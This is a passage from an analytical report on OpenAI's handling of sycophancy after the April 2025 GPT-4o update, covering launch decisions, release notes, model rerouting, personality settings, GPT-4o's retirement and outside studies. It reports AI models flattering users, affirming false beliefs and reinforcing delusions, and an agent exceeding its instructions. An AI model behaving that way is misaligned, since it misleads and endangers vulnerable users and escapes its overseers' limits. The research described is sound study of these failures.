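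A third case is much closer to emotional reliance. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely halted an "adult mode" for sexually explicit conversations. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect users and society, because there was little hard data. A lack of evidence was therefore a reason to wait. However, adult mode was a new feature rather than an update to the default model, and Newser called it another "side quest" the company had shelved, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons.

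### Does blocking work out of sight?

OpenAI may be stopping other launches without the public hearing about it. System cards cover models that OpenAI releases, so a candidate rejected in a vibe check would not normally appear in one. OpenAI could retrain that candidate and launch it a few weeks later without disclosing the rejection. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was unusual because a newspaper reported it and an OpenAI executive agreed to explain it.

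The launches that went ahead still show how strict any undisclosed rule could have been. If OpenAI had a single minimum score for mental health in November 2025, it was no higher than 0.684, because GPT-5.1 Thinking shipped with that score. If OpenAI had a rule against any clear decline in handling self-harm, it must have made an exception for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that treated a possible decline on emotional reliance as a real one would probably have delayed GPT-5.1 Instant.

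The delays to GPT-6 Astra and the downloadable model are consistent with the view that OpenAI blocks only severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks. GPT-6.1 Astra fits that view less neatly, because OpenAI had already released a model with critical hacking ability and cancelled the new one over its behaviour rather than its capabilities. But the behaviour mattered largely because a capable agent that exceeds its instructions may break into another company's systems, rather than just give unwanted advice as a chatbot might.

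The public cases suggest that OpenAI stops a launch when the harm could spread beyond the conversation, when the release could not be undone, or when the product is new and poorly understood. With routine updates to ChatGPT's default models, it tends to launch first, then monitor the model and fix problems. This has fixed some measured problems fairly quickly, as GPT-5.2 and the updates to GPT-5.5 Instant show. But OpenAI handled the sycophantic GPT-4o the same way, and its May promise was supposed to add a check before users got the model.

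OpenAI could provide better evidence without revealing unreleased products by publishing, for each launch, how many candidate models it rejected over behaviour and whether test scores or testers' objections led to each rejection.

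## Did users get opt-in testing, fuller notice and more control?

Users can check these promises more easily than the promise to block launches, because they would see an invitation, a release note or a new setting themselves. OpenAI has added many personality settings since May 2025 and now announces even quite small changes to its models, though it seldom mentions a model's faults in those announcements. Its release notes contain no invitation to test a default model before launch.

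### What became of the alpha phase?

OpenAI planned to let interested users try some models early and comment on them directly. A/B tests cannot replace this, because participants don't choose to take part and OpenAI has to infer what they thought. Volunteers who know they are testing a model can tell OpenAI, for example, that it praises everything.

Comments from alpha testers might have helped in April 2025, since the power users who noticed the sycophancy are also the most likely to volunteer. However, volunteers aren't typical users, and some might have enjoyed the flattery, so an alpha phase would have worked best alongside the A/B test.

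OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mention no opt-in trial of a default model between mid-November 2025 and the end of October 2026, and its separate *Model Release Notes* mention none between May 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI may still have run a small alpha test without mentioning it in either set of notes, since it could have recruited testers by email, on its forum or through a staff member's post.

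OpenAI has offered several other kinds of early access:

| Early access | Who could take part | Difference from the promised alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 "research preview", February 2025 | Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan | Came before the promise, and users had to pay |
| Health section of ChatGPT, January 2026 | A small group, with a waitlist for others | Tested a feature, not a new default model |
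| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Trusted partners | Users could not volunteer |
| ChatGPT's current model, for developers, August 2026 | Developers using OpenAI's programming interface | Arrived on launch day, not before |

ChatGPT's Health section came closest to opt-in testing. In January, OpenAI let in some early users and invited others to join a waitlist. When it began the wider US rollout in July, it said it had built on early testers' feedback. It could presumably have recruited volunteers to test a new default model in the same way.

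The GPT-5.6 preview had a different purpose. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it was starting with trusted partners at the US government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Developers received the August update to the ChatGPT model on 6 August, the same day as Plus and Pro users, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

Alpha models have appeared inside ChatGPT at least once. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* describes a list of alpha models that included new versions of ChatGPT's agent, which carries out tasks for the user. The release seemed accidental and OpenAI quickly reversed it, so it does not appear to have been an opt-in test.

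OpenAI also cites "early testers" in some announcements, including GPT-5.2's, but doesn't explain who they were or how it chose them. It used the same phrase about GPT-4o in March 2025, before promising an alpha testing phase, so the phrase isn't evidence of a new kind of testing.

### Does OpenAI announce small updates?

Before the rollback, OpenAI's notes on model updates varied widely in detail. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs about the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, but in November 2024 it told users only that it had updated the smaller GPT-4o mini.

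OpenAI has since announced small changes that it might once have left out, including the kind of subtle changes in manner it had promised to report. On 12 May 2025, ten days after that promise, it reported a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that was meant only to make the image tool run when users wanted a picture. In January 2026 it announced a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Two months later it told users that it had reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant.

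OpenAI's Model Release Notes did not cover every change, though. In early June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The notes record the withdrawal but have no entry for the deployment less than a week earlier.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI also reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning. It meant to change only the Light and Standard settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers, but it accidentally reduced Extended too. The notes didn't mention any of these changes until 4 February, when OpenAI restored Extended. For those 25 days, people who chose Extended for more thorough reasoning got less than before. OpenAI may not have known about the Extended cut at first, but it had made the Light and Standard cuts deliberately.

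Users also have to know where to look for notice of model changes. As of late August 2026, the Model Release Notes omitted the launches of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant and the updates to the default models on 24 June and 6 August 2026, all of which appear in the ChatGPT release notes. However, a copy of the ChatGPT release notes that runs to 30 October omits that month's update to GPT-6 Luna, which was supposed to reduce flattery, although news sites quoted OpenAI's announcement of it.

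### Does it admit their faults?

OpenAI had promised to explain known limitations whenever it announced an incremental update, "so users can understand the good and the bad". It began doing so in June 2025, when it upgraded ChatGPT's voice mode and warned of occasional drops in audio quality and rare hallucinated sounds, including some resembling advertisements. Three days later it listed features that did not work with o3-pro, a slower reasoning model for paying users.

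Those are the only two entries in the Model Release Notes with a section on limitations, and neither is about how a default text model behaves toward users. OpenAI's later notices about its default models describe the improvements it was aiming for but not what got worse.

The clearest example is the update of 6 August 2026. In the ChatGPT release notes, OpenAI offered Plus and Pro users "more reliable facts, more focused answers" and a slider for reasoning effort. It reported declines in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on self-harm, sexual content and gore in the system card published the same day, a technical document that few users will read.

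The card is still an improvement on what users got in April 2025, when OpenAI published system cards only for big launches. OpenAI's index of safety documents now lists one card for the October 2026 versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna and another for the 29 October update to Luna alone. OpenAI also sometimes corrects published cards. In September 2026, it revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on health questions because it had set up the earlier test wrongly.

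These cards are much more useful to researchers than a sentence in a release note would be, but they are less helpful to an ordinary user deciding whether to trust the new model with a personal problem. OpenAI could have served both groups by adding one line to the August notice saying that the model had done worse in difficult conversations about self-harm.

### The rerouting complaint of September 2025

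In September 2025, some users who had selected GPT-4o found that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. OpenAI had begun testing a "safety routing system", which could send individual messages to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

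Subscribers objected that they had chosen one model and been given another. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and said the model picker had become theatre. TechRadar added that users could not turn off the routing and that it was not very clear when a switch had happened.

Turley pointed out that OpenAI had mentioned the routing before, and The Decoder traced this to a blog post earlier that month. In that post, OpenAI presented the system as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but Turley described a much broader range of conversations. Someone who had read the post could still have been surprised by a switch while discussing a breakup.

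The routing first appeared in the Model Release Notes on 3 October, five days after Turley's statement. OpenAI said it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, but would now send them to the newly updated GPT-5 Instant, which handled them just as well and would help users more quickly. ChatGPT would still name the active model only if the user asked.

OpenAI had a good reason to route these messages, because an overly agreeable model could do the most harm to people in distress, and expecting them to choose a safer model themselves would be unrealistic. That is a weak reason for hiding the switch from everyone, though. A prominent warning in the middle of the conversation might feel like a rebuke, but a small label under the answer would tell users which model wrote it without interrupting them.

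The wording of the May promise covers updates to models, so it arguably required OpenAI to announce the router but not each switch between models. But its purpose was broader. OpenAI had admitted that it should have told users when it changed how ChatGPT behaved toward them, and switching models during an emotional conversation is a larger change than most updates.

OpenAI has kept the system despite the complaint. In September 2026 it stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro users from the fast model to the reasoning model, but said that ChatGPT could still switch models "for safety purposes".

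### Can users now choose ChatGPT's personality?

OpenAI has delivered the personality options it proposed in its first explanation. Users can choose a base style for ChatGPT, such as Candid or Friendly. Since 19 December 2025 they have also been able to adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji, headings and lists. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions, in which users describe how they want ChatGPT to respond, from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for most paid plans.

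OpenAI (2026) presented these options as a way to give people control over how ChatGPT "feels to use", and cited them when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. The argument is that no single manner can suit hundreds of millions of people. The April 2025 update gave everyone the manner that one group seemed to prefer. With these settings, someone who wants a warm companion for creative writing can have one, and an engineer who finds the warmth irritating can turn it off.

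One objection to letting users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm is that they can now choose sycophancy. Someone who wants ChatGPT to approve of a reckless plan may be especially likely to turn these settings up.

A model can be warm and still disagree with a user, for example by explaining kindly that a business plan will lose money. The settings are harmless if they change only the phrasing of an answer, but if they also make the model less likely to disagree, users are choosing worse advice, probably without realising it.

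Outsiders could test this by giving ChatGPT the same false claims and weak plans at the warmest and coolest settings, then comparing how often it corrects them. OpenAI's August 2026 card gives safety results for each model and update but does not break them down by personality setting.

An average across all users could easily hide a problem at the warmest setting. Suppose ChatGPT flatters users in 5% of answers at the default setting and 15% at the warmest, and one user in ten chooses the warmest. If everyone uses ChatGPT equally, the average is only 6%. But ChatGPT flatters the people who chose the warmest setting three times as often as the rest, and they may include many who come to it for emotional support.

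The Model Spec sets some limits on what users can choose. In September 2025 OpenAI created a "root" level for rules that nobody can override in a conversation. In October it added a root-level section discouraging behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. On paper, users can ask for a warmer ChatGPT but can't allow it to encourage dependence. This protects against the most worrying result of too much warmth, but it wouldn't necessarily stop ChatGPT from praising poor work.

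OpenAI also decides which personalities and models users can choose. In March 2026 it removed the "Nerdy" style, saying that it wanted to simplify the options and improve responses, and moved the people who had chosen it to the default personality. Paying users can often go back to an older model, since OpenAI generally keeps one for 90 days after releasing its successor. But the sycophantic GPT-4o was an update within a model, and OpenAI's notes on such updates, including those to GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026, include no option to return to the previous version.

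### Did the public help set the defaults?

The default personality still matters for people who never open the personality settings. In April 2025, OpenAI raised the idea of public input on the default. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI found that their views largely agreed with its Model Spec and adopted some changes where they did not.

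In its notes on the September 2025 revision of the Spec, OpenAI credited the survey with several improvements, though it did not say which ones. OpenAI has since said that it is investing in this kind of public feedback, but its release notes on the next three revisions, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, don't mention any public input.

A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate worldwide opinion on a yes-or-no question to within about 3 percentage points, but its estimates for any one country are much less precise. OpenAI also decided which disagreements should change the Spec, so the survey was closer to a consultation than a vote. People who approve of a written rule against flattery may still give a flattering answer a thumbs-up. The survey could help OpenAI decide what ChatGPT should do, but it could not replace the missing alpha phase, in which users would have reacted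 to the model itself.

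## What do the removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o show?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' preferences, which had misled the company in April 2025, again influenced its decisions in August about which models to offer and how warm the new ones should sound. But GPT-4o never became the default again, and its replacement, GPT-5, did much better on OpenAI's own sycophancy evaluation.

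### Removal and return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Users began complaining on Reddit almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some had lost a model their work depended on, and others felt they had lost a companion. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. On X, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o.

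Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within 24 hours, while Platformer dates Altman's announcement to Sunday 10 August. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they depended on for work had been a mistake.

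He was also worried about that attachment. In a post of 10 August, quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, he wrote that most users could keep a clear line between reality and role-play but "a small percentage cannot", and that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce a fragile user's delusions. Techzine reports that he gave a "heartbreaking" reason for the attachment: some users said nobody had ever supported them before.

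Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that free users did not get GPT-4o back when it returned, and that Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used it to decide when to retire it.

### OpenAI makes GPT-5 warmer

OpenAI also changed GPT-5 itself. By mid-August, Altman had promised a warmer model and more control over its personality, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025). OpenAI then announced on X that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said that users would notice touches like "Good question" or "Great start", which it described as "not flattery", and that internal tests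 showed no rise in sycophancy.

OpenAI had made no such check before the April update, so this was an improvement. But OpenAI published no figures, and the sycophancy scores in GPT-5's system card predated the change. It also left the update out of its Model Release Notes, although it had promised to announce subtle changes in manner like this one.

The version of GPT-5 Instant that did badly on OpenAI's first tests of emotional reliance and mental health was dated 15 August, so it was probably the warmer one. Because OpenAI gave no score for the launch version, outsiders cannot tell whether the added warmth affected the results.

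Some people objected to the update for the opposite reason to the #Keep4o protesters. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's input differed from sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it had not before.

Whether "Good question" is flattery depends on which questions the model praises. If it praises 80% of good questions and 20% of poor ones, users can learn something from the praise, but if it praises 80% of both, the praise is empty, however gently worded. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the model good and bad drafts of the same work and comparing how often it called each a great start.

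### From assurance to retirement

Over the next months, users kept asking Altman to promise that GPT-4o would stay. In late October 2025, their questions dominated a livestreamed Q&A. He said GPT-4o was "a model that some users really love" and was also causing some users harm "that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now, and said OpenAI hoped eventually to build models that people liked more. The Wall Street Journal described this in its report on the retirement, which To Vima carries in full as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*.

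The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarizes the Journal's report, says that Altman promised to keep the model accessible for paying adults, but omits the qualification "at least for now." A subscriber who heard the promise secondhand could reasonably have expected to keep the model for more than another three months.

There were signs in November that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o. On the 6th, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post, but Wu quotes it from a copy made at the time. On the 18th, OpenAI told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from its programming interface (API). This version was updated to match the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as 17 February 2026.

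On 29 January, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models.

OpenAI also said there were "no changes at this time" in the API. That was accurate in that it announced no new changes, but it removed chatgpt-4o-latest four days after the ChatGPT retirement, as already planned. Older, fixed versions of GPT-4o remained available, the latest from November 2024. Wu notes that OpenAI had planned in March 2025 to release a fixed version with that month's improvements but had not done so when the study appeared in August 2026. People who switched to the API could therefore keep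 using a version of GPT-4o, but the one they had known in ChatGPT was available only briefly.

The notice OpenAI gave has varied a great deal:

| What OpenAI removed | Removal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
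| o3, from ChatGPT | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| First GPT-4o version, from the API | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | 184 days |

Developers got more notice than ChatGPT subscribers, because OpenAI normally promises them at least three or six months, depending on the model. Subscribers may have depended on GPT-4o just as much. After the August backlash, Platformer argued that people deserve at least several months to switch models, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI came close to that standard with o3 but not with GPT-4o, the model whose users had protested most.

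### Why did OpenAI retire it?

In its announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the company had improved the personality, creativity and customisation of newer models in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users. The announcement did not mention sycophancy or safety.

The Journal's report, in To Vima, adds a third reason. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. Staff also worked on how to announce the retirement respectfully to people who would be upset.

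These reasons are compatible, since declining use would have made it easier to remove a model that OpenAI already considered risky. But OpenAI's announcement omitted a concern that Altman had voiced publicly three months earlier, so users had to judge the decision without an important part of the case for it. Some concluded that OpenAI did not value a small group of customers.

OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1% figure represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. Another outside estimate that circulated was 800,000, which is 0.1% of 800 million users.

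The percentage is low partly because of OpenAI's own choices. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty was a subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. OpenAI was also sending some emotional messages to other models, regardless of which one the user had picked. Low usage was still a real reason to stop maintaining an old model, but these conditions discouraged people from using it.

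### What the protesters said they had lost

Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and had since helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. "Getting rid of it is evil," he said. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona had made her more confident and made her feel more alive.

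Other people described GPT-4o as a practical aid. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reports that some used it to prepare for medical appointments and get through flare-ups of illness. One user proposed that OpenAI charge $10,000 a month for it to find out how badly people needed it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from the week or so after the first removal. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. Among the 611 posts that fitted at least one, about two-thirds expressed an emotional bond.

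Lai also found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to contain protests about rights. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. This suggests OpenAI might have avoided some of the anger, even if not the grief, by letting people leave GPT-4o in their own time.

Wu collected a much larger set, of 61,846 original #Keep4o posts in 38 languages up to the end of March 2026. Wu had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, sort them into categories. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and a post could count under two reasons:

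| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Only about 2% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Most protesters were not looking for help switching to another model, so better instructions would have done little to satisfy them.

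Both studies describe committed protesters rather than typical users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study posted an average of about ten times each. People who were glad that GPT-4o was gone had little reason to use the hashtag.

Users who protested the shutdown felt misled as much as they felt loss. "OpenAI calls it '0.1% usage'. We call it betrayal," wrote one quoted in Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports that a petition to save the model gathered more than 21,000 signatures.

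Supporters were still campaigning for GPT-4o after its retirement, and in October 2026 they used an online Q&A with Altman to ask for it back, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One had proposed that OpenAI release the finished model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without its training data or methods, so that others could run it. He argued that OpenAI could not consistently call the model both too outdated to offer and too valuable to give away. However, publishing the weights would end OpenAI's ability to withdraw the model or add safeguards, which matters if the company had found its harms hard to contain. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API altogether in January 2027.

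### Why sell it for six more months?

Critics asked why OpenAI had kept selling the model. In Futurism, Harrison Dupré (2026) called it "an especially sycophantic version of the chatbot" and noted that it was at the centre of lawsuits over users' deaths. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor on OpenAI's well-being council, told the Journal that GPT-4o "kept a lot of people glued to it". Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group for people harmed by chatbots, said its retirement was overdue. Most of the roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion his group had compiled involved GPT-4o. These cases don't establish how risky GPT-4o was compared with other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days and far more people used it.

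OpenAI's own test results strengthen the critics' case. The company reported that GPT-4o was far more sycophantic than GPT-5, but within days it was selling GPT-4o again, and it continued for about six months.

OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It also spoke of "treating adults like adults" and expanding choice within appropriate safeguards. On this view, adults who know that a model flatters are entitled to use it anyway. OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, so most of its former users did not regain access.

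The argument from autonomy is weakest for the people at greatest risk, because someone the model has drawn into a delusion may be the most eager to keep using it and the least able to see the harm. OpenAI also did not limit the restored model to people who already relied on it. Doing so would have given them time to adjust without exposing new subscribers.

Respect for users' autonomy is also an awkward defence of OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-4o in August, because the company overrode the same adults' wishes by retiring it in February. Low usage was a weak reason to retire the model if it was safe enough for them, and OpenAI needed a stronger justification than user preference for selling it if it was too dangerous. The best answer is that OpenAI needed time to build a replacement that people would accept. It said the improvements were "now in place", although many protesters disagreed.

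Removing the model could cause harm too. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing a support system. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist, was not surprised by users' attachment, since people also develop strong feelings for cars and houses.

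Lai describes earlier research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Its users spoke of the closure as a deletion, a departure or a death. None of this shows that keeping GPT-4o would have been safer, but it supports withdrawing a model gradually and with clear warning. OpenAI removed GPT-4o abruptly, restored it, offered an assurance with no end date, and then gave fifteen days' notice before retiring it.

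No one has published a count of how many people GPT-4o helped or harmed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) may help explain why such different accounts could both be true. It tested how well three OpenAI models responded to scripted users in distress, including some in crisis. GPT-4o averaged 8.41 out of 10 for recognising a crisis, against 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, and its scores varied about twice as much. In one scenario, where a child gradually reveals self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. With results this inconsistent, GPT-4o could have responded well to one person in danger and missed the signs in another.

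### What this means for the promises

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour did not strictly cover the return of GPT-4o, because restoring an old model isn't a launch. OpenAI had a test that could have counted against releasing a sycophantic new model, but it had no stated rule for withdrawing an old model that did badly on that test.

The return also exposed a problem with OpenAI's promise to base training more on long-term satisfaction. Many protesters had used GPT-4o for months and valued it enough to campaign for it, which looks much like long-term satisfaction. If people become attached to a flattering model, training on lasting approval may reward flattery even more than training on thumbs-up clicks does.

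In August, OpenAI let people who wanted GPT-4o select it but kept a less sycophantic model as the default, whereas in April it had let good user reactions decide what everyone got by default. The August approach was a better way to respond to a vocal minority. The warmer GPT-5 update was closer to the April approach because it changed the model for everyone in response to complaints, though OpenAI said it had checked for sycophancy first.

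### Can a model be warmer without being more sycophantic?

Many people who missed GPT-4o cited its warmth, and OpenAI tried to restore that in later models without the flattery. This is possible only if warmth and sycophancy can be separated. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as how much a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. In the paper's tests, a model is sycophantic if it affirms a user's false belief, so a gentle correction is warm without being sycophantic.

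The researchers tested whether training for warmth also produces sycophancy. They took chatbot replies from real conversations with people, rewrote them to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They compared each retrained model with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

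Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

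The researchers also used the same conversations to train three of the models, including GPT-4o, to give colder answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so this kind of training does not by itself cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability. They were mostly still able to answer correctly, but had become less likely to contradict the user.

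A likely explanation is that people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other, and models learn from what people write. Training a model to sound kind may therefore also teach it to avoid disagreement.

However, the researchers trained the models to be warm without also rewarding them for correcting mistakes. OpenAI can do both, and it had already used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. The experiment shows that training for warmth tends to make models more sycophantic if developers do nothing to prevent it, but not that warmth and sycophancy are inseparable. The tests also used factual questions, so they are weaker evidence about unearned praise.

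Instructions can have a similar effect to training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a test in which a system prompt told two models to be warmer. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with training, but errors still rose by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in the other when users stated false beliefs. This is relevant to ChatGPT because OpenAI used a new system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

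More encouragingly, Keeman and Keeman found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which averaged between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. The newer models recognised crises better but were worse at avoiding risky advice, especially when users described panic attacks. If these results are right, OpenAI improved at least one aspect of safety without making its models less empathetic.

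But the study is weak evidence that the protesters were wrong about lost warmth. Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in their usual manner. They used an automated grader, and most empathy scores were close to the maximum. They also tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, rather than the GPT-5.2 that most ChatGPT users had by then, and they didn't directly measure sycophancy.

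OpenAI's results since August 2025 suggest that the balance is difficult to strike. OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.1 Instant regressed on emotional reliance and mental health. One user who objected to losing GPT-4o called GPT-5.2 "patronising" and complained that it "constantly tries deescalating everything". Three days before the retirement, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant again to make its tone "more measured and grounded". It published no sycophancy score for that update or for January's more conversational prompt.

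## Do outside tests find later ChatGPT models less sycophantic?

Most outside tests have found later models less sycophantic than GPT-4o, with the clearest improvement in how they respond to delusional users. There is less evidence about everyday flattery, which GPT-5 still produced often, and about false claims. Researchers have run most of these tests through OpenAI's API rather than in ChatGPT, which can change the results considerably.

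### Answering a delusional user

On 10 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal cited two independent studies as signs of progress, according to Digital Trends. One, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, came from the City University of New York and King's College London. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same long conversation between a chatbot and "Lee", a researcher playing a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be developing a consciousness, and helped Lee log evidence for his belief.

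The researchers then sent each model further messages from Lee, such as a suggestion that he stop his psychiatric medication. They sent 12 of these messages with no earlier conversation, again after the first 50 turns, and again after all 116. They sent another four only after the full conversation. Coders with psychology training scored the answers from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written them. The risk score averages the scores for four behaviours, including accepting the delusion as true and advising Lee to act on it. The safety score averages those for four others, including offering another explanation and suggesting outside help.

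| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o became less safe as the conversation grew. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation, and its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation grew. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that it also refused to write a letter for Lee that endorsed his delusion.

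The coders agreed closely on the answers that several of them scored, so differences in scoring can't explain such a wide gap between the two models. But the researchers tested the models with only one fictional user and collected one answer per message. They also used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which they describe as less sycophantic than later versions, so the improvement since the spring of 2025 may be larger than the gap in these scores.

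The conversation with Lee also shows that GPT-5 could still be drawn deep into a delusion. The chatbot that became Anima was GPT-5 Instant, running in ordinary ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after OpenAI had published its much-improved sycophancy score. Three months later, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted the same material. The researcher was deliberately leading GPT-5 on, so the conversation doesn't show how often this happened to real users.

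### More than 50,000 simulated conversations

The other study the Journal cited came from Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of models from several companies and 157 artificial users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges graded 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

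In the results, published on 31 August 2026, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models.

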